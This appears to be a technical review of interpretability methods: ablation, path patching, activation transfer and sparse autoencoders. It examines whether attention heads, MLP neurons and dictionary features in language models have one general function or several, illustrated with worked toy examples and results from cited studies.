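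The large gaps for neurons do not prove that MLP blocks have several unrelated functions. Different neurons in a block could perform the same general function on different subjects, just as someone could split a floppy-ear detector into a detector for each breed. Each group of neurons would then look specific to its own task.

Counting the circuits a component appears in is also a risky way to count its functions, because the attribution methods disagree about which components belong to a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

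In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where the heads attended on 16 prompts from each task. One head put 76% of its attention on the start-of-text marker. Another attended mainly to the body of the prompt, including the digits in addition problems, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. The third split its attention between the start marker and the prompt, where it favoured the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

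Li and Subramani discuss both superposition and general-purpose machinery as explanations for the overlap. Two tasks will share a head or block if they use different features in it, or if it does something every task requires, such as converting tokens into a more useful form. Removing the component harms both tasks in either case, so the overlap is compatible with either explanation.

The three heads give some support to the idea of general machinery. One description fits the first head in all six tasks. The second head's description, "attends to the tokens that matter for the task", is almost as vague as calling a brain region's function "sensorimotor integration". The head might have one matching rule for digits, truth values and names, or a separate rule for each. We can't tell which by looking at its attention, but we might by inserting its query from an addition problem into an IOI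 prompt.

A component can also belong to two circuits without having the same effect in both, or without having any effect on its own. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble impaired language, such as that of people with aphasia. In seven cases, the sets for two different tasks shared heads. Removing only the shared heads never produced the intended impairment on either task.

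### A shared core among relation-specific heads

Contextual entrainment is a language model's tendency to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, a model is more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo" if the prompt first says "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." An earlier study found attention heads whose removal reduces this effect and concluded that they were largely specific to one relation, such as a country and its capital. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested whether the heads contribute to entrainment across more relations than that study concluded.

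They used 19 relations in four families, including "is a part of" and "is a kind of". For each relation, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the correct answer. They also ran one search on a mixture of all the relations. Their measure of success was

recovery = (margin with heads removed − margin with heads intact) / margin lost to the distraction

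The margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the distracting one, and both terms of the numerator use the distracting prompt. A recovery of 1 therefore means that the ablation exactly undoes the distraction, and a higher value means that it pushes the model further toward the right answer than it was before the distraction.

Heads found on one relation had an average recovery of 1.40 on that relation, 0.96 on others in its family and 0.84 on relations in other families. If the heads were specific to one relation, their recovery on other families should have been close to zero. The 80 heads from the mixed search did slightly better than the relation-specific ones, with a recovery of 1.46. About 33 of them also appeared in a typical relation-specific set, whereas two random sets of 80 heads would share about six. Heads that the relation-specific searches rarely found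 had a recovery of 0.08.

Zheng and Shi conclude that each relation-specific search finds a mixture of a general core and a remainder that depends on the relation or its family. Removing the core raised the margin by 2.9 on average, while removing the family and relation remainders added 1.0 and 1.2. The heads in the remainder may also have other functions. On a separate test without distractions, the intact model had the right answer among its top three predictions 82.9% of the time. That share rose to 84.1% without the heads from the mixed search but fell to 72.2% without those found on countries and capitals. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on a single relation also picks up heads that help the model recall ordinary facts.

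The evidence favours one broad function for the core heads over many narrow ones. The description "copies the answer from an earlier sentence of the same form" covers all 19 relations, and the results on untested relations are what we would expect if it were correct. But these results are for sets of 80 heads. A set can work on every relation even if some of its heads handle only a few, and an individual head could still use different rules to recognise capitals and colours.

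### When other components compensate

Removing an important component can barely change a network's output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, three "name mover" heads help produce "Mary". The model normally scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

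Compensation can make a head with one function look specific to one task. Suppose that when the head that copies names and answers is removed, other heads can take over copying names but not answers. Accuracy might then fall from 95% to 93% on the stories and from 90% to 50% on multiple-choice questions. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the head only copies answers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) warns against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it does no damage.

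Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed:

growth = effect of removing the candidate without the main heads − effect of removing it with them

A perfectly dormant backup can provably look exactly like an irrelevant component as long as the main heads are present, so a second measurement with those heads removed is necessary. A method that uses both measurements scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, against 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cross-task test would be more reliable if researchers removed the backups for each task along with the head.

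Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They studied models judging whether statements are true or false. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied this signal gradually and measured how much later neurons and similar small units contributed to the correct verdict. They describe the size of the change as a dose:

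λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Here a is the main neuron's normal activation on a statement, m is the midpoint between a and its activation on the opposite statement, and v is the value that the researcher inserts. The dose is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neuron no longer favours either verdict, and −1 when it has the activation for the opposite statement. Between 1 and −1, a later unit's contribution was close to a straight line:

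contribution = c + γλ

Of the 81 later units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the main signal in the normal model and opposes it less as that signal weakens. It follows the same rule after an ablation, although it then appears to compensate for the ablated component. One such neuron in Gemma 2 9B worked against the correct verdict in the normal model and supported it once the researchers had reversed the main signal strongly enough. One description covers both behaviors, but someone who saw only those two states might report two functions, "suppresses the verdict" and "backs up the verdict".

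In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that could respond to the intervention responded linearly, all with negative slopes. This is evidence against calling those heads dormant. The practical problem remains, because an ablation still measures the effect of losing the component minus whatever later components make up.

### Damage from unnatural activations

Ablation can also do too much damage. The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) warns that removing a head can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal operation. The network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the head's function.

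The dose formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the main neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, with a midpoint of 4. Setting the activation to 0 gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2, which moves it further from normal than its value on the false statement. If the two activations are 5 and 3, setting the activation to 0 gives a dose of −4. Setting every activation to zero therefore applies different doses to different pairs of statements.

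The main results of both large cross-task studies hold under other ablation methods. Li and Subramani repeated their test with mean ablation and found average gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. Han and colleagues found similar results with zero, mean and resample ablation. Zheng and Shi replaced their core heads' outputs at the answer position with those from the same prompt without the distracting sentence. This undid 60% of the distraction, compared with 6.5% for the rarely found heads. Zero ablation had a larger effect, but part of its effect may have come from the unnatural activations it produces.

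If a component has several functions, mean ablation can replace its output with a mixture of them. Suppose a head writes (1, 0) when copying a name and (0, 1) when copying an answer. Its mean over equal numbers of both is (0.5, 0.5), which it never writes in either task. In a story, mean ablation would halve the name signal and add half of an answer signal. Researchers can avoid the mixture by averaging over stories alone, but this requires deciding in advance that stories and multiple-choice questions are separate cases.

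## Path patching: what a component reads and who uses its output

Path patching measures a component's effect along one route, from that component to another chosen one, whereas ablation measures its effect through every part of the network that depends on it. Path patching can therefore show which earlier components an attention head depends on and which later ones use its output.

### The four runs

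Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method. It requires an original text, an altered text that differs in the property of interest, a sender (usually one attention head) and a receiver. The receiver can be the network's final output or a single input to a later head: its query, its keys or its values. The researcher then runs the network four times:

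1. Run it on the altered text and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original text and store the activations.
3. Run it on the original text again, but give the sender its output from the altered text. Hold every other attention head at its original output, let the MLP blocks recompute, and record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run it on the original text once more, changing only the receiver, to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and measure how far the network's preference for the right answer has moved.

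A small invented network shows how path patching separates the routes. Head A writes a number a to the residual stream. Head B reads a and writes b = 2a, and head C reads both and writes c = a + b. The network's score for the right answer is a + c. On the original text, a is 1, b is 2, c is 3 and the score is 4. On the altered text, all four values are 0.

| What the researcher changes | Score | Drop |
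|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| A's output, for everything that reads it (activation patching) | 0 | 4 |
| Only the route from A to the final score | 3 | 1 |
| Only the route from A to C | 3 | 1 |
| Only the route from A to B | 2 | 2 |

The third run tests the route from A to C. It sets a to 0 but holds b at 2, so C computes 2 instead of 3. The fourth run returns a to 1 and gives C the value 2, so the score is 3. The drops for the three routes add up to 4 because this network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. In a real transformer, the drops for each route may not add up to the total drop.

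Some studies, such as *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), do not hold other components fixed. In the invented network, b would then also fall to 0, C would compute 0, and the score would drop by 3 instead of 1. The larger drop includes A's effect through B, so it does not show that A affects C directly. Even in the original method, the direct routes can pass through MLP blocks, because Wang and colleagues hold only attention heads fixed.

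The altered text determines what a patch can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that deal with the language. Neither patch would find a component that registers only that the answer is a place, because the answer is a place in all three sentences. A researcher who changes only the names in a story may mistake a head that copies any kind of content for one that copies only names.

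### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task from the previous section ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"). Their altered texts had the same grammar but three unrelated names. They worked backwards from the network's output.

Patching the route from each head to the output identified the three name movers mentioned earlier. These heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues then found four heads that affect the name movers' queries. When they patched the routes from these heads to the queries, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John", so they called the four heads S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject of the sentence. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and patching the routes into their values identified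 four earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The complete circuit has 26 heads and reproduces 87% of the full model's average preference for the right name.

Ablating an S-inhibition head would also have lowered the score for "Mary", but it would not have shown that the head works by changing where the name movers attend. This matters for counting functions because one requirement for a single function was that later components use the output in the same way.

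For example, two of the four repetition detectors are induction heads, which usually make the next word of a repeated sequence more likely. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how this works, so it remains unclear whether the induction heads produce the same output in both situations and only its use differs.

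The other two detectors attend to the first "John", whereas the induction heads attend to the word after it. All four supply information about the position of the first "John". Replacing their output with output from a sentence where that position differed had at least 88% of the effect of making the same change at the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8%. Two routes can therefore serve one function, so counting routes can overstate the number of functions.

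Heimersheim and Nanda compare such redundant routes to an OR gate. Either route is enough to produce the answer, so altering only one does nothing. Researchers can detect both by patching in the opposite direction, from the original text into the altered one, because restoring either route restores the answer.

A single route can also carry more than one kind of information. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about which name to avoid and another about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both had changed. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" was close to

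2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to "Mary" instead. The name signal t is 1 if original, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it concerns "Mary". With both signals intact the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. Reversing only the position signal gives −1.32, against a measured −0.99, so the model then prefers "John".

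A path patch that changes all the names at once yields one number for this route, so it does not show that there are two signals. Two signals do not necessarily mean two functions, though. "Suppresses attention to the repeated name" describes the heads' effect on the name movers with either signal, and the signals are two kinds of evidence about which name is repeated.

### What a route leaves open

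Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to test a hypothesis about many routes at once. They feed the original text to the routes that are important under the hypothesis and a different text to the rest. The more the model's prediction error changes, the worse the hypothesis. They point out that finding the important parts of a network "does not consider what computations they perform."

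Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to two induction heads in a small attention-only model. The routes in the standard account of induction explained 28.2% of the two heads' effect. Adding routes for nearby information and longer repeated patterns raised the figure to 55.2%. Much of the remaining error came from words that had appeared before but did not continue a repeated sequence. One of the heads seemed to attend to earlier words according to how likely they were to recur, a behavior the researchers call parroting. Adding the routes needed for parroting raised the figure to 73.5%.

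This head could have two functions, induction and parroting. Alternatively, it could have one copying operation with two ways of choosing what to copy, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe it in their discussion. Or it could simply copy whatever is likely to recur. All three descriptions involve the same routes, so path patching cannot distinguish them.

### One circuit in two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether the indirect-object circuit is also used for other tasks. They first found a similar circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, then studied the Colored Objects task, where a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask for the colour of the pencil. Like indirect-object identification, this task requires the model to pick one word from a short list of candidates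 and copy it.

Path patching identified 32 heads as important to at least one of the two tasks, and 25 of them (78%) were important to both. The same mover heads copied names in one task and colours in the other. The tasks differed mainly in how the movers' queries came to favour the right word. In the indirect-object task, three inhibition heads steered the movers away from the wrong name. In Colored Objects, three other heads collected information from the question and steered the movers toward the right colour.

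The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads, and a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

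This is good evidence for a general description of what the inhibition heads write. The description, "makes later heads avoid whatever this head attends to", came from a task about people's names and correctly predicted the effect on colours. But the researchers set where the heads attended, so the edit did not test the rule that normally determines this. That rule may well differ between the tasks, because the heads depend on a repetition with names but attended to colours that had not been repeated. A head's output can have one general function even if its attention follows several matching rules.

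The 78% overlap is less informative by itself, for the same reasons as shared circuits found by ablation. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure the overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a related problem in its own experiments. Two tasks share heads, but both require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might combine evidence in both tasks or might only help produce the answer. The paper says that tasks can share circuits, but advises against assuming that they will in a new setting.

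### The same facts under different instructions

Tasks about names and colours also differ in content. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the content fixed and changed only the instruction. Each prompt stated whether three connections in a small graph were present: A to B, B to C, and A to C. They asked the model either whether both steps of the path from A through B to C were present or whether A connected directly to C.

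In each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they selected three attention heads, labelled H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. They measured two quantities:

influence = (later site's value after a push of +2 − its value after a push of −2) / 4

importance = margin for the right answer − margin after mean ablation

The pushes are measured in standard deviations along a direction that distinguishes the two instructions. Unlike in path patching, all the components in between could respond, so the influence includes effects through indirect routes.

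Changing the instruction changed the pattern of influence in every model. In the smallest model, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238, while its influence on the residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346. In the four models where Mohapatra and Bassett compared both quantities, the pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance. But this comparison is weak evidence about heads, because the residual-stream site made up at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance pattern. With heads alone, the difference was statistically uncertain in all four models.

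A second experiment, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, used two instructions, one asking whether fact 1 was present and the other asking the same about fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett took the average difference between the activations that the two instructions produced at an early layer. Adding this difference while the prompt still asked about fact 1 made both models answer about fact 2. The edit, applied in both directions, switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts differed, while random edits of the same size switched none.

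The edit also changed which fact the later heads responded to. The table gives the average squared change in a head's output when one fact switches between present and absent, before and after the edit.

| Head | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 2.7 → 2.3 |
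| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 1.1 → 1.9 |

Someone could describe H3 as having two functions, one for each fact, with the task deciding which is active. Or it could have one function with the task as an argument:

h = g(fact t)

where t is the number of the requested fact. A function in a computer program works this way when it looks up entry t in a list. It returns different entries for different values of t, but nobody would say that it has a separate function for each entry.

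The table supports a single function, because each head responds about as strongly to the newly requested fact as it did to the old one. If each head had separate functions, it would be a coincidence for their strengths to match in all four heads. A single function would also require the two responses to point in the same direction, which equal strength does not prove.

The single function may be simpler than looking up a fact. In this experiment, the requested fact is also the answer to the question, so a head that only carried the answer, after earlier components had worked it out, would respond to fact 1 before the edit and fact 2 afterwards. The results for other heads fit this explanation. The median head in the late layers scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means that a head's response has moved entirely to the other fact. It is unlikely that so many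 heads would change their selection independently.

With only two values of t, two separate rules may still be a shorter description than a single function. An edit that made the model read fact 3 would help test this, because the same heads should then respond to fact 3 if they compute a single function. The heads may also be parts of something larger, since returning H2 or H3 to its unedited output while keeping the early edit undid only 0.6% to 1.6% of the shift in the model's answer.

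### Does the connection between two heads change?

Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether the task changes how H3 responds to H2. They pushed H2 in two directions and recorded the resulting changes in its own output, a₁ and a₂, and in H3's output, b₁ and b₂. From these they built a response map:

M = ½ (b₁a₁ᵀ/‖a₁‖² + b₂a₂ᵀ/‖a₂‖²)

Multiplying a change in H2 by M predicts the change in H3. If both outputs were single numbers, M would be an average ratio of H3's change to H2's. Each prompt has two maps, one made with the early edit and one made without it.

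They then changed H2 in a new way, giving it the output it has when one of the facts is different. The map made in the same condition predicted H3's response better than the average of the two maps did, with a mean squared error 53.6% lower in Gemma and 5.0% lower in Qwen. The matching map's error was 18% as large as the error from predicting no change in Gemma and 81% as large in Qwen, so in Qwen even the matching map predicted little of H3's response.

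A component with a single nonlinear function can have connections that change with the task, so such changes don't by themselves show that it has several functions. For example, if a neuron's activation is ReLU(x + y − 1), raising x from 0 to 1 raises the activation by 1 when y is 1 but has no effect when y is 0. A researcher would need two response maps for this neuron, even though it performs one operation.

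Another result from the same study resembles this example. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned the two models on graph questions, some of which required two connections to be present. When the other connection was present, and the fact could therefore affect the answer, H3's squared response to an identical change in H2 was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. Mohapatra and Bassett leave open whether a shared head uses different features in different tasks, or the same features with different effects on later components.

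### Heads that write the name of the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found attention heads whose output describes the current task. To read a head's output, they multiplied it by the matrix the model uses to turn its final residual stream into scores for words. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave high scores to "cities" and "towns" when the prompt asked for a country's capital, and to "companies" and "firms" when the prompt asked who makes a product.

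Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a head shared by two tasks may function differently in each. The words differ, but the description "writes the kind of thing that the answer should be" covers both cases. It also predicts, for example, that the head should write something like "languages" when the question is what people speak in Brazil.

Another head in the same model fits this description less well. It writes "opposite" when the task is to give an antonym and "multiple" when the task is to give a plural. Both words name a relation between the question and the answer rather than a kind of answer. A description that covers both heads, such as "writes a word about the task", is vaguer and partly repeats how Yang and colleagues chose the heads. A head qualified if, for at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of its ten top-scoring words was on a list of words describing the task.

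These heads seem to represent the task independently of how the prompt expresses it. On average, 73% of the heads for a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. Yang and colleagues also copied the heads' average activations into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Activations from either style of capital-city prompt made the model more likely to give the capital, but those from prompts about currencies did not. This rules out a head that writes the same signal for every task, but it doesn't distinguish one function that takes the task as an argument from several functions, since either would produce different outputs for capitals and currencies.

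### Moving an activation from one task to another

A more direct test takes part of a component's activity from task A and inserts it into task B. For the head that copies "Anna" in the story and the option letter C in the multiple-choice question, a researcher can move the query from the multiple-choice question into the story. If the head uses one matching rule for both tasks, the query still matches "Anna", but if it uses a separate rule for each, the query doesn't match and the head attends to the first token instead.

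Suppose the attention score for "Anna" is 8 when the query matches and 0 when it does not, the first token always has a score of 4, and the other positions are negligible. The head gives "Anna" e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁴), or 98%, of its attention when the query matches, and e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁴), or 2%, when it does not.

| Moved from the question into the story | If the head has one function | If the head has two functions |
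|---|---|---|
| The query | 98% of its attention stays on "Anna" | Its attention to "Anna" falls to 2% |
| The whole output | "C" becomes more likely, as it would in the question | "C" may gain little, if different later components use names and options |

We can test how the head selects what to copy by patching its query, and how later components use its output by patching that output. The second test is weaker because a head with two matching rules could send both kinds of output to the same components.

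Both tests need controls. A query from another story should leave the attention on "Anna", and a query from a text where the head is inactive should not. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two more controls when copying head outputs between prompts. One takes the output from a prompt that follows the same rule with different, random tokens, which shows whether the effect depends on particular words. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads.

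Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran a test of this type on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using five families of tasks: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke selected heads whose removal damaged performance on one family in particular and whose activations showed which task the model was doing. For many of these heads, restoring the activations in the same prompt also repaired most of the damage. Quirke then moved activations into a matching prompt that required a different operation.

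None of the tested heads clearly transferred the operation. In one case, Quirke moved a head's activation from a problem about adding times to one about subtracting them, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. A control activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The patch had moved general information about the prompt, which would have looked like a transfer of addition without the control.

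These failures do not show that the heads have several functions. The target prompt still asked for subtraction, and other components could have passed that instruction on. A head may also receive the choice of operation from elsewhere, in which case transferring its activation would not be enough to change the operation. Quirke's method worked when the prompt left the task open, with a known task vector added to the residual stream raising success from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. A successful transfer would therefore be much more informative than a failed one.

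### When patching part of an activation misleads

Quirke's patches carried a lot of unrelated information because they replaced a head's whole activation. Researchers can try to avoid this by replacing only one direction in the activation, often one found by training. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even if the network does not normally use that direction for the task.

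Their explanation involves two directions at right angles to each other. One differs between the two prompts, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the other, but it is dormant, meaning that it has the same value for both prompts. Halfway between them lies a direction that seems to do both jobs:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of each activation is disconnected and the second is dormant. Prompt 1 has the activation (1, 0) and prompt 2 has (−1, 0). The output depends only on the dormant coordinate and is 0 for both prompts. Their values along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so copying prompt 1's value into prompt 2 adds √2 times v, or (1, 1). This changes prompt 2's activation to (0, 1) and its output from 0 to 1. Copying the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output at 0.

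Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that even intuitively good explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

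The same arithmetic could also mean that the activation contains two real signals that normally cancel out. The direction at right angles to v is (1, −1)/√2, and copying prompt 1's value along it adds (1, −1) to prompt 2, which changes the output by −1. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but consider it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly.

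In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. In the example, 1 and −1 add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. They found that a common training method favours such parts because it rewards larger effects without limit. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

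The same problem could affect the test on the head that copies names and options. If a researcher trains a direction in the head's query, and patching that direction stops the head from attending to "Anna", the result would suggest that the head has two matching rules. But if patching the whole query leaves the head's attention on "Anna", the training may have found a direction that the head does not normally use to distinguish stories from questions.

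## Decomposing activations and weights into features

With patching, a researcher has to guess which functions a component might have and test them one by one. Decomposition methods divide a network's activations or weights into many simple pieces without such a guess. The researcher then interprets the pieces that a component uses and asks whether they are related.

### The sparse autoencoder

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) calculates how much of each dictionary entry to use for an activation vector x, and its decoder adds the entries up:

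f_i = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of entry i, f_i is the entry's activation, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder weights W_e and the biases b_d and b_e to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ f_i

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, the sparsity term, penalises the total activation and so favours explanations that use few entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) fixes every direction at length 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the sparsity term by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

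The toy network that stored five features in two dimensions shows what the sparsity term does. Suppose the dictionary contains the five directions and the network's activation vector is (0.31, 0.95). The autoencoder can reconstruct this vector from B alone with an activation of 1, or from A and C with activations of 1.62 each, for a total of 3.24. Training favours B because its total is smaller. But if A and C are both present at full strength, the vector is (0.19, 0.59), and the reconstruction with the smallest total activation is B at 0.62. The autoencoder therefore activates B instead of A and C, which is the same mistake the network makes on these rare inputs.

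Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many dictionary entries had much clearer meanings, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak method because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network cannot access.

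Each entry's direction in this SAE has one number per neuron, so a researcher can count the entries in which a given neuron's number is large. For attention heads, researchers usually train an SAE on the combined output of a layer's heads and measure how much of each entry comes from each head. They have surveyed all the heads in GPT-2 small this way. The simplest interpretation is that a component that contributes to many unrelated entries has many functions.

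An SAE can find fewer entries than a neuron has functions. Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition by allowing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They illustrate why with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features (A, B, C and D) that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. An SAE would find only one entry here, because the neuron's activation is identical for A and B.

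### The count depends on the dictionary

More often the count of functions is too high, or at least arbitrary, because it depends on the size of the dictionary. The 512-entry dictionary had one entry for base64, a format that writes data as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three, and the 16,384-entry dictionary had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. A neuron that contributes to base64 text might appear to have one function with the 512-entry dictionary and three with the 4,096-entry one.

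The three entries correspond to differences in the network's behaviour. One responds mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. After a digit, the network assigns a lower probability to another digit, probably because its tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. Splitting can therefore reveal real differences in behaviour, but these don't establish that the network has three mechanisms.

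The word "the" is a more extreme case, with over a hundred entries for different contexts in one dictionary. In a small dictionary, an entry for "the" in mathematical prose makes general words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. Larger dictionaries have separate entries for "the" in machine learning, which makes "classifier" more likely, and in abstract algebra, which makes "subgroup" more likely. Cunningham and colleagues also found separate entries for the apostrophes in "let's", "I'll" and "don't".

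Bricken and colleagues mention that such entries might form a single family with two arguments, the token and its context. This resembles the head that returned whichever fact the question requested. They also conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. The right level of description would then depend on whether a researcher is studying the clusters or their members.

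Larger dictionaries also cause absorption, in which a specific entry takes over cases that belong to a general one. Chanin and colleagues described this in *A is for Absorption* (2024). An entry that seems to detect words starting with S might be inactive on "short" because a separate entry for "short" already includes the first-letter information.

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the rest of the meaning of "short" as (0, 1), so its activation on "short" is (1, 1).

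| Dictionary | Entries used for "short" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | (1, 0) at 1 and (0, 1) at 1 | 2.00 |
| Absorption | (0.71, 0.71) at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower loss. A researcher who uses the second dictionary to study a head that copies the first letter of every word will find that the head writes the S entry for "sand" and "silver" but not for "short". The dictionary causes this exception, which could lead the researcher to reject a correct general description of the head.

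*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tested whether any SAE dictionary gives a complete list of indivisible features. Adding some entries from a large dictionary to a small one improved its reconstruction of activations, so the small dictionary had been missing information. A second SAE, trained on the directions of a large dictionary's entries, broke many of them down further. An entry for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

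### One copying function, many entries

Even a perfect SAE would give a misleading count for an attention head, because each entry stands for a single direction and a head can write in many. Suppose a head copies whichever name it attends to, and its outputs for four names are

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1)

Four entries, one for each name, reconstruct every output exactly. A single entry for "copied name" would have to point between the four names' directions, along (½, ½, ½, ½). Its best activation for any name is ½, which leaves a squared error of ¾. So unless the sparsity term is very strong, training will produce four entries even though the head follows one rule. For a head that copies a thousand different words, it could produce about a thousand entries.

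Neurons pose the opposite problem because each neuron's output always lies along one direction. An SAE trained on the output of one ReLU neuron therefore needs only one dictionary entry, whatever the neuron responds to.

| Component | Functions | Entries in its output |
|---|---|---|
| Head that copies any of 1,000 words by one rule | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Head that copies 500 names by one rule and 500 other words by another | 2 | About 1,000 |
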